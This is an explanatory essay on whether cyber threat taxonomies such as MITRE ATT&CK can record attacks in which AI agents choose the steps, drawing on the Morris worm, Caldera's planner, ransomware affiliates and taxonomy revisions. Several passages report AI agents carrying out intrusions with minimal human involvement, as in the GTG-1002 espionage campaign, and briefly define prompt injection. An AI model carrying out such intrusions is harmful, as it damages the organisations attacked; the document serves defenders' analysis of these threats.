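# Can cyber threat taxonomies describe attacks delegated to AI agents?

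## What a threat taxonomy records and what it means to delegate an attack

A threat taxonomy is an organised list of named attack behaviours or attack types, which security teams use to describe and compare incidents. Two companies that suffer break-ins may hold different evidence, such as a log of sign-ins at one and a copy of a malicious program at the other. If both use the same names for what happened, an analyst can tell whether the intruders worked in similar ways, and a third company can check whether its own alarms would have gone off. The best-known taxonomy is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour seen in real intrusions. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it.

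Since 2025, some attackers have delegated attacks to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act, reads the result and chooses its next action. In a delegated attack, a person sets the goal and the agent chooses most of the steps. The code and tools around the model, called scaffolding, let the agent keep working for hours.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, argue that ATT&CK does not yet fully describe such attacks. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they labelled 13,873 actions taken by accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. Every action fitted an ATT&CK category, but ATT&CK had no identifier for an AI system chaining the stages of an attack together or deciding mid-intrusion where to go next. They think these behaviours set the most dangerous accounts apart.

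One could argue that ATT&CK can describe attacks delegated to AI agents because it lists behaviours, and stealing a password is the same behaviour whoever decided to do it. How far that argument holds depends on what an entry contains and how people use it.

### Tactics, techniques and procedures

An ATT&CK record has three layers. A tactic is the purpose an action serves within an intrusion, such as getting in or stealing credentials; MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls it the "why". A technique is a named way of achieving a tactic, with an identifier such as T1190, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of it. A procedure is how someone carried out a technique in one case.

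Suppose an office worker wants to know who has drawn her name in the staff gift exchange. The list is on the shared computer at reception. She finds the administrator password on a note under the keyboard, signs in, looks up which account belongs to the organiser, and copies the spreadsheet from that person's folder. An analyst could record the affair like this:

| Procedure | Tactic | Technique |
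|---|---|---|
| Signed in with the password from the note | Initial Access | Valid Accounts, sub-technique Local Accounts (T1078.003) |
| Ran the command `net user` to list the accounts on the machine | Discovery | Account Discovery (T1087) |
| Copied the spreadsheet from the organiser's folder | Collection | Data from Local System (T1005) |

A single real procedure may need several labels. MITRE gives an example that combines three behaviours. An intruder uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to insert code into the process that handles sign-ins, then reads passwords from that process's memory.

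The right label can also depend on the attacker's purpose. *MITRE ATT&CK: Design and Philosophy* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), in which MITRE's staff explain how they build the catalogue, gives the example of an intruder who deletes files. The deletion belongs under indicator removal if the aim is to avoid detection, and under data destruction if the aim is to deprive the owner of the files. The command may be identical, so the analyst has to infer the intention from what else happened, as analysts did long before attacks were delegated to models.

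### The Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK

The Cyber Kill Chain is the older and coarser of the two schemes. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin divided an intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponisation (packing malicious code into a file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. They argued that an intruder has to get through every phase, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack. For each phase, the defender collects indicators of compromise, which are shareable signs of an attack such as a file hash, address or domain, and uses them against the next attempt. They had in mind "manually operated" intrusions, in which someone eventually has "hands on the keyboard" inside the network, rather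 than the automated worms of earlier years.

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 for internal use. Its researchers were staging mock intrusions in a closely monitored part of the corporate network and needed consistent names to measure how well they detected behaviour known from real attacks. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. By October 2026 the part covering company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Unlike the phases of the Kill Chain, the tactics have no fixed order, because an intruder's immediate aims change during an attack. Strom and colleagues name three design principles. Descriptions take the adversary's point of view. Entries follow activity seen in the real world, with some allowance for published research that attackers are likely to copy. The level of detail should let a defender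 connect an action to a countermeasure; they find the Kill Chain too general for this and a database of individual software flaws too specific. MITRE distributes the catalogue in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence between organisations. It also keeps a companion catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems such as prompt injection, in which text makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions.

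### Goal, controller and trace

The gift-exchange story has a goal, a controller and a trace. The goal is to learn a name. The controller is whoever or whatever chooses the next step, and the trace is the sequence of actions that an attack leaves in logs and on machines. In this story the worker both supplies the goal and acts as the controller, so there is little reason to separate the two roles.

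They separate as soon as she gets help. A friend might write her a script that signs in, lists the accounts and copies the file. The script is then the controller, but it runs the same commands whatever it finds. Planning programs can vary what they do. Caldera, MITRE's tool for imitating attackers to test defences, works out a sequence from the conditions attached to each action and, as *Bounty Hunter* (2025) describes it, reacts to unexpected results during the run. With an AI agent, the worker could type that she wants to know who has her name. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) similarly distinguishes earlier automation, which followed predefined workflows that people updated by hand, from agents, which revise their actions as new observations come in.

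*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), which predates these AI agents, proposed describing each event in an intrusion by its adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim. The study notes *The Diamond Model* explain that the model also separates the adversary operator, who conducts the intrusion, from the adversary customer, who stands to benefit. An agent does much of the operator's job, but the notes describe the operator as a "hacker" or one or more persons. Control also doesn't pass to the agent all at once. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025, for instance, people kept control of the final download of data.

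### Two ways a record can mislead

After the spreadsheet is taken, the reception computer's log shows that an administrator signed in, someone or something ran `net user`, and a file was copied. The worker, the script and the agent could each have left the same entries, so an analyst would give all three the same record. Timing may help a little in telling them apart, since people type slowly, but a script is also fast and an agent can wait between commands.

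Even an intruder and a colleague can be hard to tell apart in a trace. In 2011 Lockheed Martin found someone in its network using legitimate credentials. Its director of cybersecurity told Dark Reading that his team first took the intruder for "a new person in the department" (*How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack*, 2013).

Software for testing defences depends on the labels staying the same whether a person or a program controls the attack. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads reports about real attackers, writes matching commands and loads them into Caldera, which runs them without human intervention. With the best model tested, a playbook averaged about 27 actions, and 84% of them executed successfully. Defenders can therefore practise against behaviour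 that originally came from people, even though a model selected the commands and a program issues them. An investigator who wants to know what chose the steps needs other evidence, such as the prompts, which may be out of reach because the attacker and the AI company hold them. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* notes that when attackers put questions to public AI services, much of the activity happens outside the target organisation's view.

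Conversely, a record can make one attacker look like two. Suppose the worker gives her agent the same request on two evenings. On Monday it signs in, lists the accounts and copies the spreadsheet. On Tuesday it opens the mail program first, finds the message in which the organiser sent out the pairs, and stops there. Tuesday's record has an email technique that Monday's lacks, and no account discovery. The worker, agent and goal were the same both times, and the records differ because the agent chose different steps. Someone comparing them might well conclude, however, that two people with different habits had used the computer.

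Human intruders also vary their methods, so this is a matter of degree. Designers may also want variety. *Bounty Hunter* compares attack-imitation tools on "path variety", among other criteria, because trying only one route to a goal tests a defence rather weakly.

### Does ATT&CK assume that the adversary chose each step?

Read literally, the founding documents give the charge some support. Strom and colleagues define procedures as the specific implementation "adversaries have used" for a technique, and a tactic as the adversary's reason for performing an action. They want defenders to follow the adversary's motivation from one action to the next. The Diamond Model's main axiom is more direct. As quoted in Recorded Future's *Applying Threat Intelligence to the Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, it holds that behind each event in an intrusion is an adversary "taking a step toward an intended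 goal". The Strom paper's wording is old but still matters, because MITRE's *ATT&CK specification overview* presents the current data format as a codified expression of that paper.

MITRE's criteria for adding a technique, however, do not include whether a person chose the action. To judge whether a behaviour deserves its own technique, MITRE's staff consider what it accomplishes, how it works, who uses it, what it requires, and how defenders can detect or prevent it. One of their worked examples is SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a badly secured web form. They note that software automates this and that people are unlikely to do it by hand, but they still file it with other attacks on exposed servers under Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) rather than giving it a separate technique.

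A more recent entry addresses authorship more explicitly. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, which lists what MITRE changed between versions 18 and 19, includes a technique for creating written material such as phishing lures and fake job advertisements. The technique covers text that attackers write manually, commission from third parties or produce with AI tools. This is good evidence for the reply that ATT&CK leaves authorship out by design, at least at the level of the technique. But if an agent's involvement changed how defenders could detect or prevent some behaviour, MITRE's own criteria would give a reason to list that behaviour separately.

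The reply is weaker once analysts describe attackers as well as actions. ATT&CK has profiles of named groups, which list the techniques each group has used, and separate profiles of software. Strom and colleagues tell contributors to credit a group with the techniques "directly performed by adversaries". What a program does without adversary interaction belongs on the program's page, with a link to the group. To apply this rule, a contributor has to know whether the adversary or the program performed each action. A talk at MITRE's conference, summarised on the page for *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, stressed the need to tell human-driven actions from automated malware behaviour when labelling reports.

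An agent doesn't fit well on either the group page or the software page. If the contributor lists the agent's steps under the group, the group's profile will include choices that none of its members made. If the steps go under the software, the page for a general-purpose agent could eventually include a large part of the catalogue, and would be little help in predicting what the agent will do next time.

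Authorship matters even more in campaign analysis, the practice of linking separate intrusions to one attacker. Hutchins and colleagues give an example from March 2009, when Lockheed Martin received three malicious emails in three weeks. The third had a new sender, a new subject and an attachment that exploited a flaw unknown to the software's maker. But it came through the same internet address as the second email, its code was disguised with the same encryption method under a different key, and the program it would have installed was identical to the earlier ones. The defenders recognised the repeated parts and stopped the attack. Hutchins and colleagues expected such repetition because attackers must reuse tools to keep intrusions economical, and they also mention convenience, personal preference and ignorance as reasons.

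An agent that writes new code for every target would make attacks easier to vary. It would not by itself replace the rented servers and addresses, so some of the links would probably survive. The habits are harder to interpret because two unrelated attackers who use the same model might come to resemble each other, and one attacker might look different from week to week. Techniques were never enough for attribution, and Strom and colleagues advise against relying on them alone because many groups share them.

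### Three questions for a delegated attack

An agent's actions can be labelled if an analyst can match each one to an existing technique without stretching the definition. Anthropic's 13,873 observations suggest that this will usually be possible.

Two obstacles can keep the choice of steps from being recorded. The evidence may be missing, because the logs hold only commands and the prompts are elsewhere, or it may exist but the format may have no field for it. In its description of the GTG-1002 campaign, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces, MITRE writes that the agents worked with "minimal human involvement". This is in ordinary prose, so a program that sorts campaigns by technique identifier will miss it.

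Security teams use ATT&CK to write detection rules, find gaps in their defences, imitate known attackers and exchange intelligence about them. These uses had limits before AI agents arrived. Running `ipconfig`, a command that displays network settings, counts as a discovery technique, but administrators run it so often that an alert each time would be useless. In a case study of 144 detection rules in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*, the ATT&CK labels alone did not show how deep or how good the coverage was. When a rule fails against an agent, it is therefore worth checking whether the rule would have caught a person who took the same steps.

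## Worms and automated red teams: earlier attackers that chose their own steps

Programs chose the steps of attacks long before language models existed. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine and runs without attaching itself to other software. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that the worm spread to thousands of them and disrupted connections for days. *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, a later paper by Spafford, describes it as the first major attack on computers across a whole network.

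### The Morris worm

On each machine it entered, the Morris worm read configuration files and network information to build its own list of other computers it could reach, then attacked them in random order. It had three ways of breaking into a computer over the network. Once one worked, it marked the computer as infected and skipped the remaining methods. Between rounds of attacks it tried to crack passwords, starting with blank ones and variations on the user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the machine's own dictionary. With a cracked password, it could try the same person's accounts on other machines.

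An analyst today could label most of this with ATT&CK. Building the list of computers is Remote System Discovery (T1018), breaking in through flawed network software is Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210), and working through likely passwords is a form of Brute Force (T1110).

Morris could not call the worm back because its code contained nothing to stop it spreading. He phoned Andy Sudduth at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 the next morning with three short instructions for stopping the worm. By then the network and its machines were so overloaded that the warning took more than 24 hours to get through.

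The worm's choices were limited to what Morris had written. One of its three methods worked only on VAX computers and crashed the target program on Sun machines. Spafford thinks someone could have written a working Sun version in hours, but the worm could not write one itself. Staff at Purdue University found that creating a folder with a certain name prevented infection, and the worm had no routine for getting round it. Having several methods did help it against partial repairs, as the Purdue staff found when it reinfected machines with a corrected mail program.

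By the morning of 4 November, teams at MIT and Berkeley had turned captured copies of the worm back into readable code. They could see exactly how it selected each step, but could not tell from the code why Morris had released it. Some people said it was a harmless experiment or a demonstration of poor security, but Spafford objected that they were guessing at a motive from the program's behaviour. With an AI agent, investigators could easily have the opposite problem. If they can get hold of the prompt, they may find the goal in plain English, but the reasons for each later step are harder to establish.

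### A taxonomy with a place for autonomous programs

After the worm and another break-in later that month, the American defence research agency DARPA set up an emergency response team, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. Its incident records became the raw material for an early threat taxonomy. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, describe an incident as a chain of seven parts:

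attacker → tool → vulnerability → action → target → unauthorised result → objective

In Howard and Longstaff's taxonomy, an action and its target form an event. An attack covers everything from the tool to the unauthorised result, and an incident adds the attacker and the objective and often includes several attacks. For one of the worm's break-ins, the attacker is Morris, the tool is the worm, and the vulnerability is a programming error. The action is bypassing a security check on a target computer, and the result is increased access. The objective is harder to fill in. The overloading of machines is also hard to classify, because Howard and Longstaff define denial of service as intentional and nobody knew whether Morris intended it.

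One of the scheme's eight kinds of tool is the "autonomous agent". Howard and Longstaff define this as a means of exploiting a vulnerability with "a program, or program fragment, which operates independently from the user", and give viruses and worms as examples. Howard's earlier *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995* (1997) has a stricter definition, under which the program must select its own target systems. A malicious login program that records passwords unattended does not qualify, because a person chose which machine to put it on.

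This captured much of the distinction between controllers. "User command" covers a person typing, "script or program" covers a fixed sequence, and "autonomous agent" covers a program that makes some of the choices. In 1998, an analyst could have classified a delegated attack by recording a person as the attacker and an AI agent as the tool. Howard and Longstaff define an attacker as "an individual" but an action as a step taken by "a user or process". Their definitions therefore allow a program to act but assign responsibility for the attack to a person.

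The category was still rather crude, because it grouped a virus that copied itself into every file it found with more selective programs. Howard and Longstaff also told analysts to record only the highest category of tool, and they ranked toolkits, which are packages of attack programs, above autonomous agents. If an intruder used a toolkit that contained a worm, the analyst would record only the toolkit.

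They accepted that rule because they wanted categories that did not overlap. Howard had tried the Morris worm on an earlier taxonomy of security flaws and found that it belonged in several categories. It was a malicious program that copied itself, it exploited accidental programming errors, and its password guessing did not fit easily anywhere. ATT&CK instead lets an analyst give one intrusion as many technique labels as it needs.

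CERT's records also show how little a good category helps if nobody fills it in. Howard applied an earlier version of the scheme to 4,299 incidents reported between 1989 and 1995:

| Part of the record | Incidents with some information |
|---|---|
| How the intruder got access | 4,078 |
| Any tool | 778 |
| Autonomous agent | 7 (two worms and five viruses) |
| Objective | 56 |
| Specific information about the attacker | 35 |

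Howard suggests that autonomous agents may have been of little use on the internet in those years, or that people did not usually report them to CERT. But CERT's records of the tools intruders used were generally unreliable. Its staff noted typed commands in only three incidents, although Howard estimates that intruders used them in more than 80%. The staff were helping people deal with break-ins in progress, and tended to write down less once a break-in was under control. People responding to delegated attacks today are likely to have similar priorities.

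*Using a "Common Language" for Computer Security Incident Information*, Howard and Meunier's 2002 expansion of the scheme for a security handbook, kept the tool as one part of an attack. ATT&CK has no equivalent category. It gives a worm a software profile and lists the techniques the worm uses. The profile's description can mention that the worm spreads by itself, but ATT&CK has no technique identifier for a program selecting its own targets.

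### How Caldera plans an attack

Caldera began as MITRE's attempt to automate the work of a red team, the people an organisation asks to attack it as a real adversary would. In *Intelligent, Automated Red Team Emulation*, Applebaum, Miller and colleagues (2016) argued that these exercises cost too much, need too much expertise and are too hard to repeat for most organisations to run consistently. Their program emulates what an intruder does after getting in. Three of these researchers, Andy Applebaum, Doug Miller and Blake Strom, also helped write the 2018 paper on ATT&CK's design. That paper refers to adversaries and their motives throughout, but the three knew that a program could choose techniques, because they were building one.

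*Automated Adversary Emulation* (Miller, Alford and colleagues, 2018) describes how the program plans its steps. A planning problem has four parts: a set P of facts that could be true, a set A of actions, the facts I that are true at the start, and the facts G that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the program can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to G, where each action's preconditions hold when the program takes it.

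The gift-exchange story makes a small example. At the start, the program has the administrator password. The goal is to have the list of names, and four actions are available:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Has the password | Is signed in | Valid Accounts (T1078) |
| List accounts | Is signed in | Knows the organiser's account | Account Discovery (T1087) |
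| Copy spreadsheet | Is signed in and knows the organiser's account | Has the list | Data from Local System (T1005) |
| Read email | Is signed in | Has the list | Email Collection (T1114) |

At first only signing in is possible. After that the search branches. The program can read the email and reach the goal immediately, or list the accounts, which makes it possible to copy the spreadsheet. Leaving out plans with wasted steps, there are two:

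1. Sign in, list accounts, copy spreadsheet.
2. Sign in, read email.

On the two evenings in the earlier example, the worker's agent left records that might have come from different people. A planner can produce both sets of records from the same four rows.

To choose between plans, Miller and colleagues give each action a reward and divide it by the action's position in the plan, so that earlier rewards count for more:

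S(p) = R(a₁)/1 + R(a₂)/2 + … + R(aₙ)/n

Suppose signing in and listing accounts each earn a reward of 1, and the two actions that can obtain the list each earn 6. The spreadsheet plan scores 1 + 1/2 + 6/3 = 3.5 and the email plan scores 1 + 6/2 = 4, so the program chooses email. If the designer raises the reward for copying the spreadsheet to 12, that plan scores 5.5 and the program chooses it instead. Changing that one reward changes the techniques in the trace, even though the goal and the available actions stay the same.

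### Planning in an unfamiliar network

In the example, the program starts with information about everything it could find, which a real intruder lacks. Miller and colleagues point out that stealing the passwords stored on a machine may yield nothing, or credentials for accounts the intruder did not know existed. The intruder therefore cannot plan the whole attack in advance.

Caldera therefore carries out only the first action of its best plan, updates its information with the result, and plans again from the beginning. In the gift-exchange example, it would sign in and then plan again. If it read the email and found no list, it could go back to the accounts and the spreadsheet.

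To plan even a few steps ahead, the program must assume something about what it has not seen. Miller and colleagues tried three approaches. In the first, the program repeatedly invented a complete network consistent with what it knew, found the best next action in each one, and took the action that was best in the most networks. In the second, it added only a few guesses to its knowledge, such as who the administrators of a known computer might be. In the third, which they put into Caldera, the planner explored possible sequences of actions up to a fixed length. If an action would discover a computer, it added one imaginary computer to its working notes and continued from there, without guessing at the rest of the network.

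They tested the first two in a simulation, where a second program held a full description of the network and revealed only what each action would have uncovered. The first approach did better than a strategy that tried actions in a fixed order, and better than a greedy one that took the most rewarding action available without planning ahead. The second approach improved significantly on the first. The fixed-order strategy is a reasonable stand-in for the Morris worm, which also cycled through a set series of stages, so the results are some evidence that planning made a better attacker than a fixed routine. However, the simulated networks contained only accounts and computers, while Caldera's data model had 15 kinds of object.

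The evidence for the version in Caldera is weaker. Miller and colleagues report that it fully compromised laboratory networks they had set up, but they had not run rigorous trials. They found it more adaptable and much easier to extend than the hard-coded routine it replaced. However, its search grew very quickly as it covered more actions or looked further ahead. It was also not very good at pursuing a particular goal, such as breaking into one named computer, because it chose whatever seemed likely to bring the most reward soonest. To direct it at such a goal, a person had to analyse the goal and adjust the rewards by hand.

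### What the ATT&CK labels left out

ATT&CK supplied Caldera's vocabulary of actions. In the current version, each "ability" is a set of commands that carries out one technique, and an "adversary" is a profile that arranges abilities in order, as *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* explains. Confusingly, Caldera's "agent" is only the program on the target machine that receives commands and returns the results. A separate component, the planner, chooses the actions, and it has no ATT&CK label.

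In an example from Miller and colleagues, a program starts on one workstation and has to reach another. It steals Steve's credentials, uses them to sign in to a second machine and then a third, steals Ritchie's credentials there, and uses those to sign in to its destination. An analyst could label the five steps with two techniques, one for stealing credentials and one for signing in remotely. The labels would not show that the program went to the third machine because Ritchie's credentials were on it, or whether a planner or a person worked that out.

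ATT&CK gives a technique the same label however it was selected, which is an advantage for testing defences. Atomic Red Team, a library of test actions that covers 14 of ATT&CK's 15 tactics, has no planner, according to *Bounty Hunter*. Caldera has a library of more than 1,700 actions and lets users install their own planners. A security team can run the same technique from either tool and check whether its alarm goes off. If ATT&CK had a separate label for each selection method, the team would have to keep several copies of the same test.

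Caldera is therefore good evidence for the reply that ATT&CK describes behaviour, whoever or whatever chose it. MITRE staff used the catalogue this way from the early years. They could leave the planner out of the labels because they already knew which planner they were running. A company under attack has only the traces the attack leaves, and knowing whether it faces a fixed routine, a planner or a person would greatly help it predict the next step.

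### From a closed list to a language model

The three kinds of program leave different things open until the attack is under way:

| Controller | Decided during the attack | Fixed beforehand | Where an investigator could find the reasons for a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Which machines to attack and how far down its list of methods to go | The methods | In any captured copy |
| Caldera's planner | The order of actions and what to use them on | The actions, their preconditions and effects, and the rewards | On the server of whoever runs the test |
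| AI agent | The steps, the exact commands and often the intermediate aims | The person's instructions and the tools provided | Partly in prompts and outputs held by the attacker or the AI company |

Caldera can find a sequence that none of its designers thought of, but every action in it comes from a list that people wrote. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation and Red Teaming* describes Caldera as generating plans from a "pre-configured adversary model". If the list has no action for reading email, the planner cannot read email. An AI agent with command-line access can write the missing command. The Morris worm lacked a Sun version of the attack, and an agent could have tried to write one, though it might have failed. An agent can also take an instruction such as "find out who has my name" without anyone first defining the facts, effects and rewards.

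The system in *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* combines the two, since its language model writes the actions before Caldera runs them. A defender could therefore read the whole list of actions before the test began. When a command fails, the software matches the error message against prewritten patterns and applies a recovery strategy for that type of failure.

The teams that decoded the Morris worm learned the methods of every copy at once and could publish repairs for all of them. When an agent writes commands as it goes, nobody can list its methods until the attack is over, and defenders learn much less from the commands it used at one company about what it will do at the next. Malware that queries a language model falls in between, because a captured copy may at least contain the prompts.

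An agent's actions aren't limited to a fixed list, but they may still use known techniques. A command the agent has just written may read email or steal a password, and an analyst can label it accordingly. The worm's investigators could rely on the next copy behaving the same way, and a tester can look up what Caldera is able to do. A defender facing an agent can do neither, so even correct labels for everything it did yesterday don't establish what it will do today.

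## How ATT&CK absorbed cloud attacks, supply-chain attacks and ransomware affiliates

The first public version of ATT&CK, in 2015, dealt mainly with intruders inside ordinary company networks. MITRE has since extended it to cover attacks on cloud services, software that attackers tamper with before customers install it, and criminals who rent ransomware from other criminals. It did this by adding entries or by rearranging the catalogue, and rearranging made far more work for users. If MITRE ever records whether a person or an AI agent chose the steps of an attack, it will have the same two options.

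### Cloud attacks and new platforms

In 2014, an attacker got into the Amazon cloud account of Code Spaces, which stored source code for other firms, and destroyed the company's entire infrastructure. Tripwire reports that Code Spaces had to shut down. Anyone who controls such an account can delete servers without breaking into each one, so a list of what intruders do on Windows machines would miss much of the attack.

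ATT&CK sorts techniques by platform, the kind of system they work on, such as Windows or Linux. In version 6, released on 24 October 2019, MITRE added platforms for the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, for Microsoft's Azure Active Directory and Office 365, and for online software in general. It added or updated 36 techniques for these platforms. Most of the people MITRE consulted regarded the cloud as an extension of a company's network, so it put the new material in the main catalogue instead of starting a separate one. It also widened Lateral Movement, the tactic for moving from one system to another, to include access to cloud services, which intruders often gain with stolen browser cookies.

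The change made little difference to users without cloud accounts, but Hexacorn's *Att&ck updates…* noted that it broke many assumptions, such as that a platform meant an operating system. MITRE had to revise the list of platforms twice. According to MITRE's *Archived Changelog*, version 9, in April 2021, replaced the three separate clouds with one platform for rented infrastructure. In version 16, in October 2024, MITRE replaced Azure Active Directory, Office 365 and Google Workspace with the general categories Identity Provider and Office Suite. Product names had turned out to be poor categories, and a category named after one AI model would probably have the same problem.

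### Supply-chain attacks and sub-techniques

In a supply-chain attack, the intruder reaches a victim through something the victim trusts, such as a software update that the intruder altered before the supplier sent it out. ATT&CK originally covered what intruders did once they were inside, and a separate catalogue, PRE-ATT&CK, covered what came before. In version 2, in April 2018, MITRE added the tactic Initial Access to ATT&CK and withdrew two PRE-ATT&CK tactics that described the same activity. MITRE's *Turning Intelligence into Action* (2019) lists Supply Chain Compromise as a technique under Initial Access. In version 8, in October 2020, MITRE replaced the rest of PRE-ATT&CK with two more tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development.

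ATT&CK used a single supply-chain label for tampered chips, poisoned code libraries and doctored programs, which need quite different defences. In version 7, released on 8 July 2020, MITRE divided it into three sub-techniques: hardware, software dependencies and development tools, and the software supply chain. Five months later, the security company FireEye revealed that intruders had put malicious code into updates from SolarWinds, whose software manages company networks. Analysts could label that method immediately because the software supply-chain sub-technique already existed.

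Version 7 reorganised the whole catalogue along these lines. It cut 266 techniques to 156 and placed 272 sub-techniques beneath them, so anyone who had used the old labels had many to check. MITRE had published a trial version in March and allowed about three months for users to comment and plan. Even so, its own BZAR package, which looks for signs of ATT&CK techniques in network traffic, lagged behind. In October, *BZAR Update* (Fernandez, 2020) announced new names for eight techniques in the package. Renaming was not always enough, because version 7 had split some old techniques into two or more sub-techniques.

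### Ransomware affiliates

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. In ransomware as a service, one group of criminals maintains the program and others, called affiliates, use it. Huntress' *Beyond the RaaS Headlines* describes one such service, Qilin. Its operators maintain the ransomware, recruit affiliates, offer legal support, and run the payment portals and the websites that publish stolen data. The affiliates get into each victim's network, explore it, steal data and start the encryption.

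This is delegation between people. The operators supply the software, and the affiliates are the controllers because they choose the steps. ATT&CK has no single entry for such an arrangement. Under Strom and colleagues' rule for separating a group's actions from a program's, a Qilin attack divides like this:

| Part of the attack | Who or what does it | Type of ATT&CK entry |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the files | The Qilin program | Software |
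| Getting in, exploring, stealing data and launching the program | An affiliate | Group, for the affiliate |
| Maintaining the program and running the leak site | Qilin's operators | Group, for the operators |
| A series of related intrusions over a few months | An affiliate using the Qilin program | Campaign, linked to the affiliate and the program |

The division is sensible, but it means that the name Qilin is little help in identifying the intruder. Huntress lists Scattered Spider and Moonstone Sleet among Qilin's affiliates. Scattered Spider is a loose group of criminals known for talking help desks into resetting passwords, and Microsoft has linked Moonstone Sleet to North Korea. A company that finds Qilin on its machines knows which program encrypted its files, but not which affiliate got in, what else that affiliate is likely to have done, or whether paying the ransom would break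 sanctions. A single Group page listing every step from every Qilin attack would mix the habits of several affiliates and describe none of them well.

Incident responders therefore try to identify more than the ransomware brand. Sophos' *Enough attribution to count* explains that its investigators often care more about understanding a specific affiliate than about the name on the ransom note. Truesec's *Threat actor attribution handbook* divides an incident into access, persistence, discovery and impact phases and lists the attacker's tools in each. This often lets Truesec attribute one incident to more than one attacker, because the encryption program may point to the operators and the earlier tools to the affiliate.

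Affiliates can also change brands, sometimes in the middle of a case. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Ransomware Report April 2024* (2024) covers RansomHub, a new ransomware brand that was allegedly extorting the American company Change Healthcare for a second time, apparently because an affiliate had fallen out with another brand, ALPHV. An analyst counting by brand would record two attackers, although a single affiliate may have been behind both demands.

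Espionage groups cause similar confusion. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* describes Operation AkaiRyū, in which the group MirrorFace used a program that analysts had thought exclusive to another group, menuPass. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) point out in *From IOCs to Group Profiles* that defenders increasingly rely on a group's techniques and software because attackers can easily change addresses and file hashes. They add that researchers had done little to examine how distinctive these profiles of techniques and software are.

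MITRE defines a Group as a cluster of activity that the security community tracks under a common name, and acknowledges that different organisations draw the clusters differently. MITRE has also given criminals less attention than state-backed spies. According to its *Understand Adversary Tactics & Techniques*, ATT&CK focuses primarily on advanced, persistent groups, and its list of ransomware groups is incomplete because many are small.

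MITRE partly solved the problem in October 2022, when version 12 introduced Campaigns, which are groupings of intrusions over a specific period with common targets and objectives. A Campaign doesn't need a link to a known attacker, so an analyst can record a series of Qilin intrusions before anyone has identified the affiliate. MITRE converted seven existing Groups into Campaigns because they fitted the new definition better. MITRE reports that the part of ATT&CK for company networks started with 14 Campaigns and had 57 by October 2026.

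Campaign entries still don't show how the criminals divided the work. ATT&CK links a Group to a ransomware program with the same "uses" relationship whether the group wrote the program or rented it. A contributor can explain the difference only in prose.

When an AI agent carries out a Campaign, the Group linked to it may have set only the goal, whereas in an affiliate's Campaign the linked Group chose the steps. Software that reads the link can't distinguish the two cases. Naming the AI model would help less with attribution than naming an affiliate, because an affiliate keeps its habits when it changes ransomware brands, while unrelated attackers can use the same model.

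### The Defense Evasion split

Until April 2026, ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic covered nearly anything an intruder did to avoid getting caught. Hive Security (2026) calls it a catch-all of more than 40 techniques, from disguising a script to shutting down security software. These two call for different responses. A disguised program still appears in the logs, where an analyst may spot something odd, but if an intruder turns off the logging, defenders have to notice that the usual messages have stopped.

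In version 19, released on 28 April 2026, MITRE replaced the Defense Evasion tactic with two others, Stealth for hiding and Defense Impairment for breaking the defences. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* reports that MITRE presented the plan at its conference the previous October, giving users about six months' warning. The split changed only labels, and D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) notes that no adversary changed their behaviour that day.

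MITRE reused the old identifier, TA0005, for Stealth and gave Defense Impairment a new one, TA0112. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of its security software, explains that each stored alert keeps the label it had when it was triggered. A search for TA0005 therefore returns older alerts about every kind of evasion, together with newer alerts about only hiding.

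Suppose a company detects six attempts to hide and four attempts to switch off security software in March, and the same numbers in May, after updating its rules. A chart that counts only TA0005 alerts shows ten in March and six in May, because the updated rules put attempts to switch off security software under a different identifier. A manager might reasonably but wrongly conclude that attacks had fallen by 40%. To get the right total, the team has to search for both identifiers.

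MITRE also changed some techniques. It had created Impair Defenses (T1562) in version 7 to group behaviour that stops defences from working. Less than six years later, it merged that technique and two of its sub-techniques into Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) and gave the remaining sub-techniques new identifiers. Two days before the release, Hive Security had written that the sub-technique identifiers would stay the same.

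MITRE published a crosswalk, a table that matches old labels to new ones, and D3 Security notes that most technique identifiers did not change. Elastic updated the rules it supplies, but customers had to remap the rules they had written themselves. Elastic told them to decide, for each rule that still carried the old tactic, whether the behaviour avoided detection or disabled a control. MITRE moved a few techniques to other tactics altogether and listed some under both Stealth and Defense Impairment.

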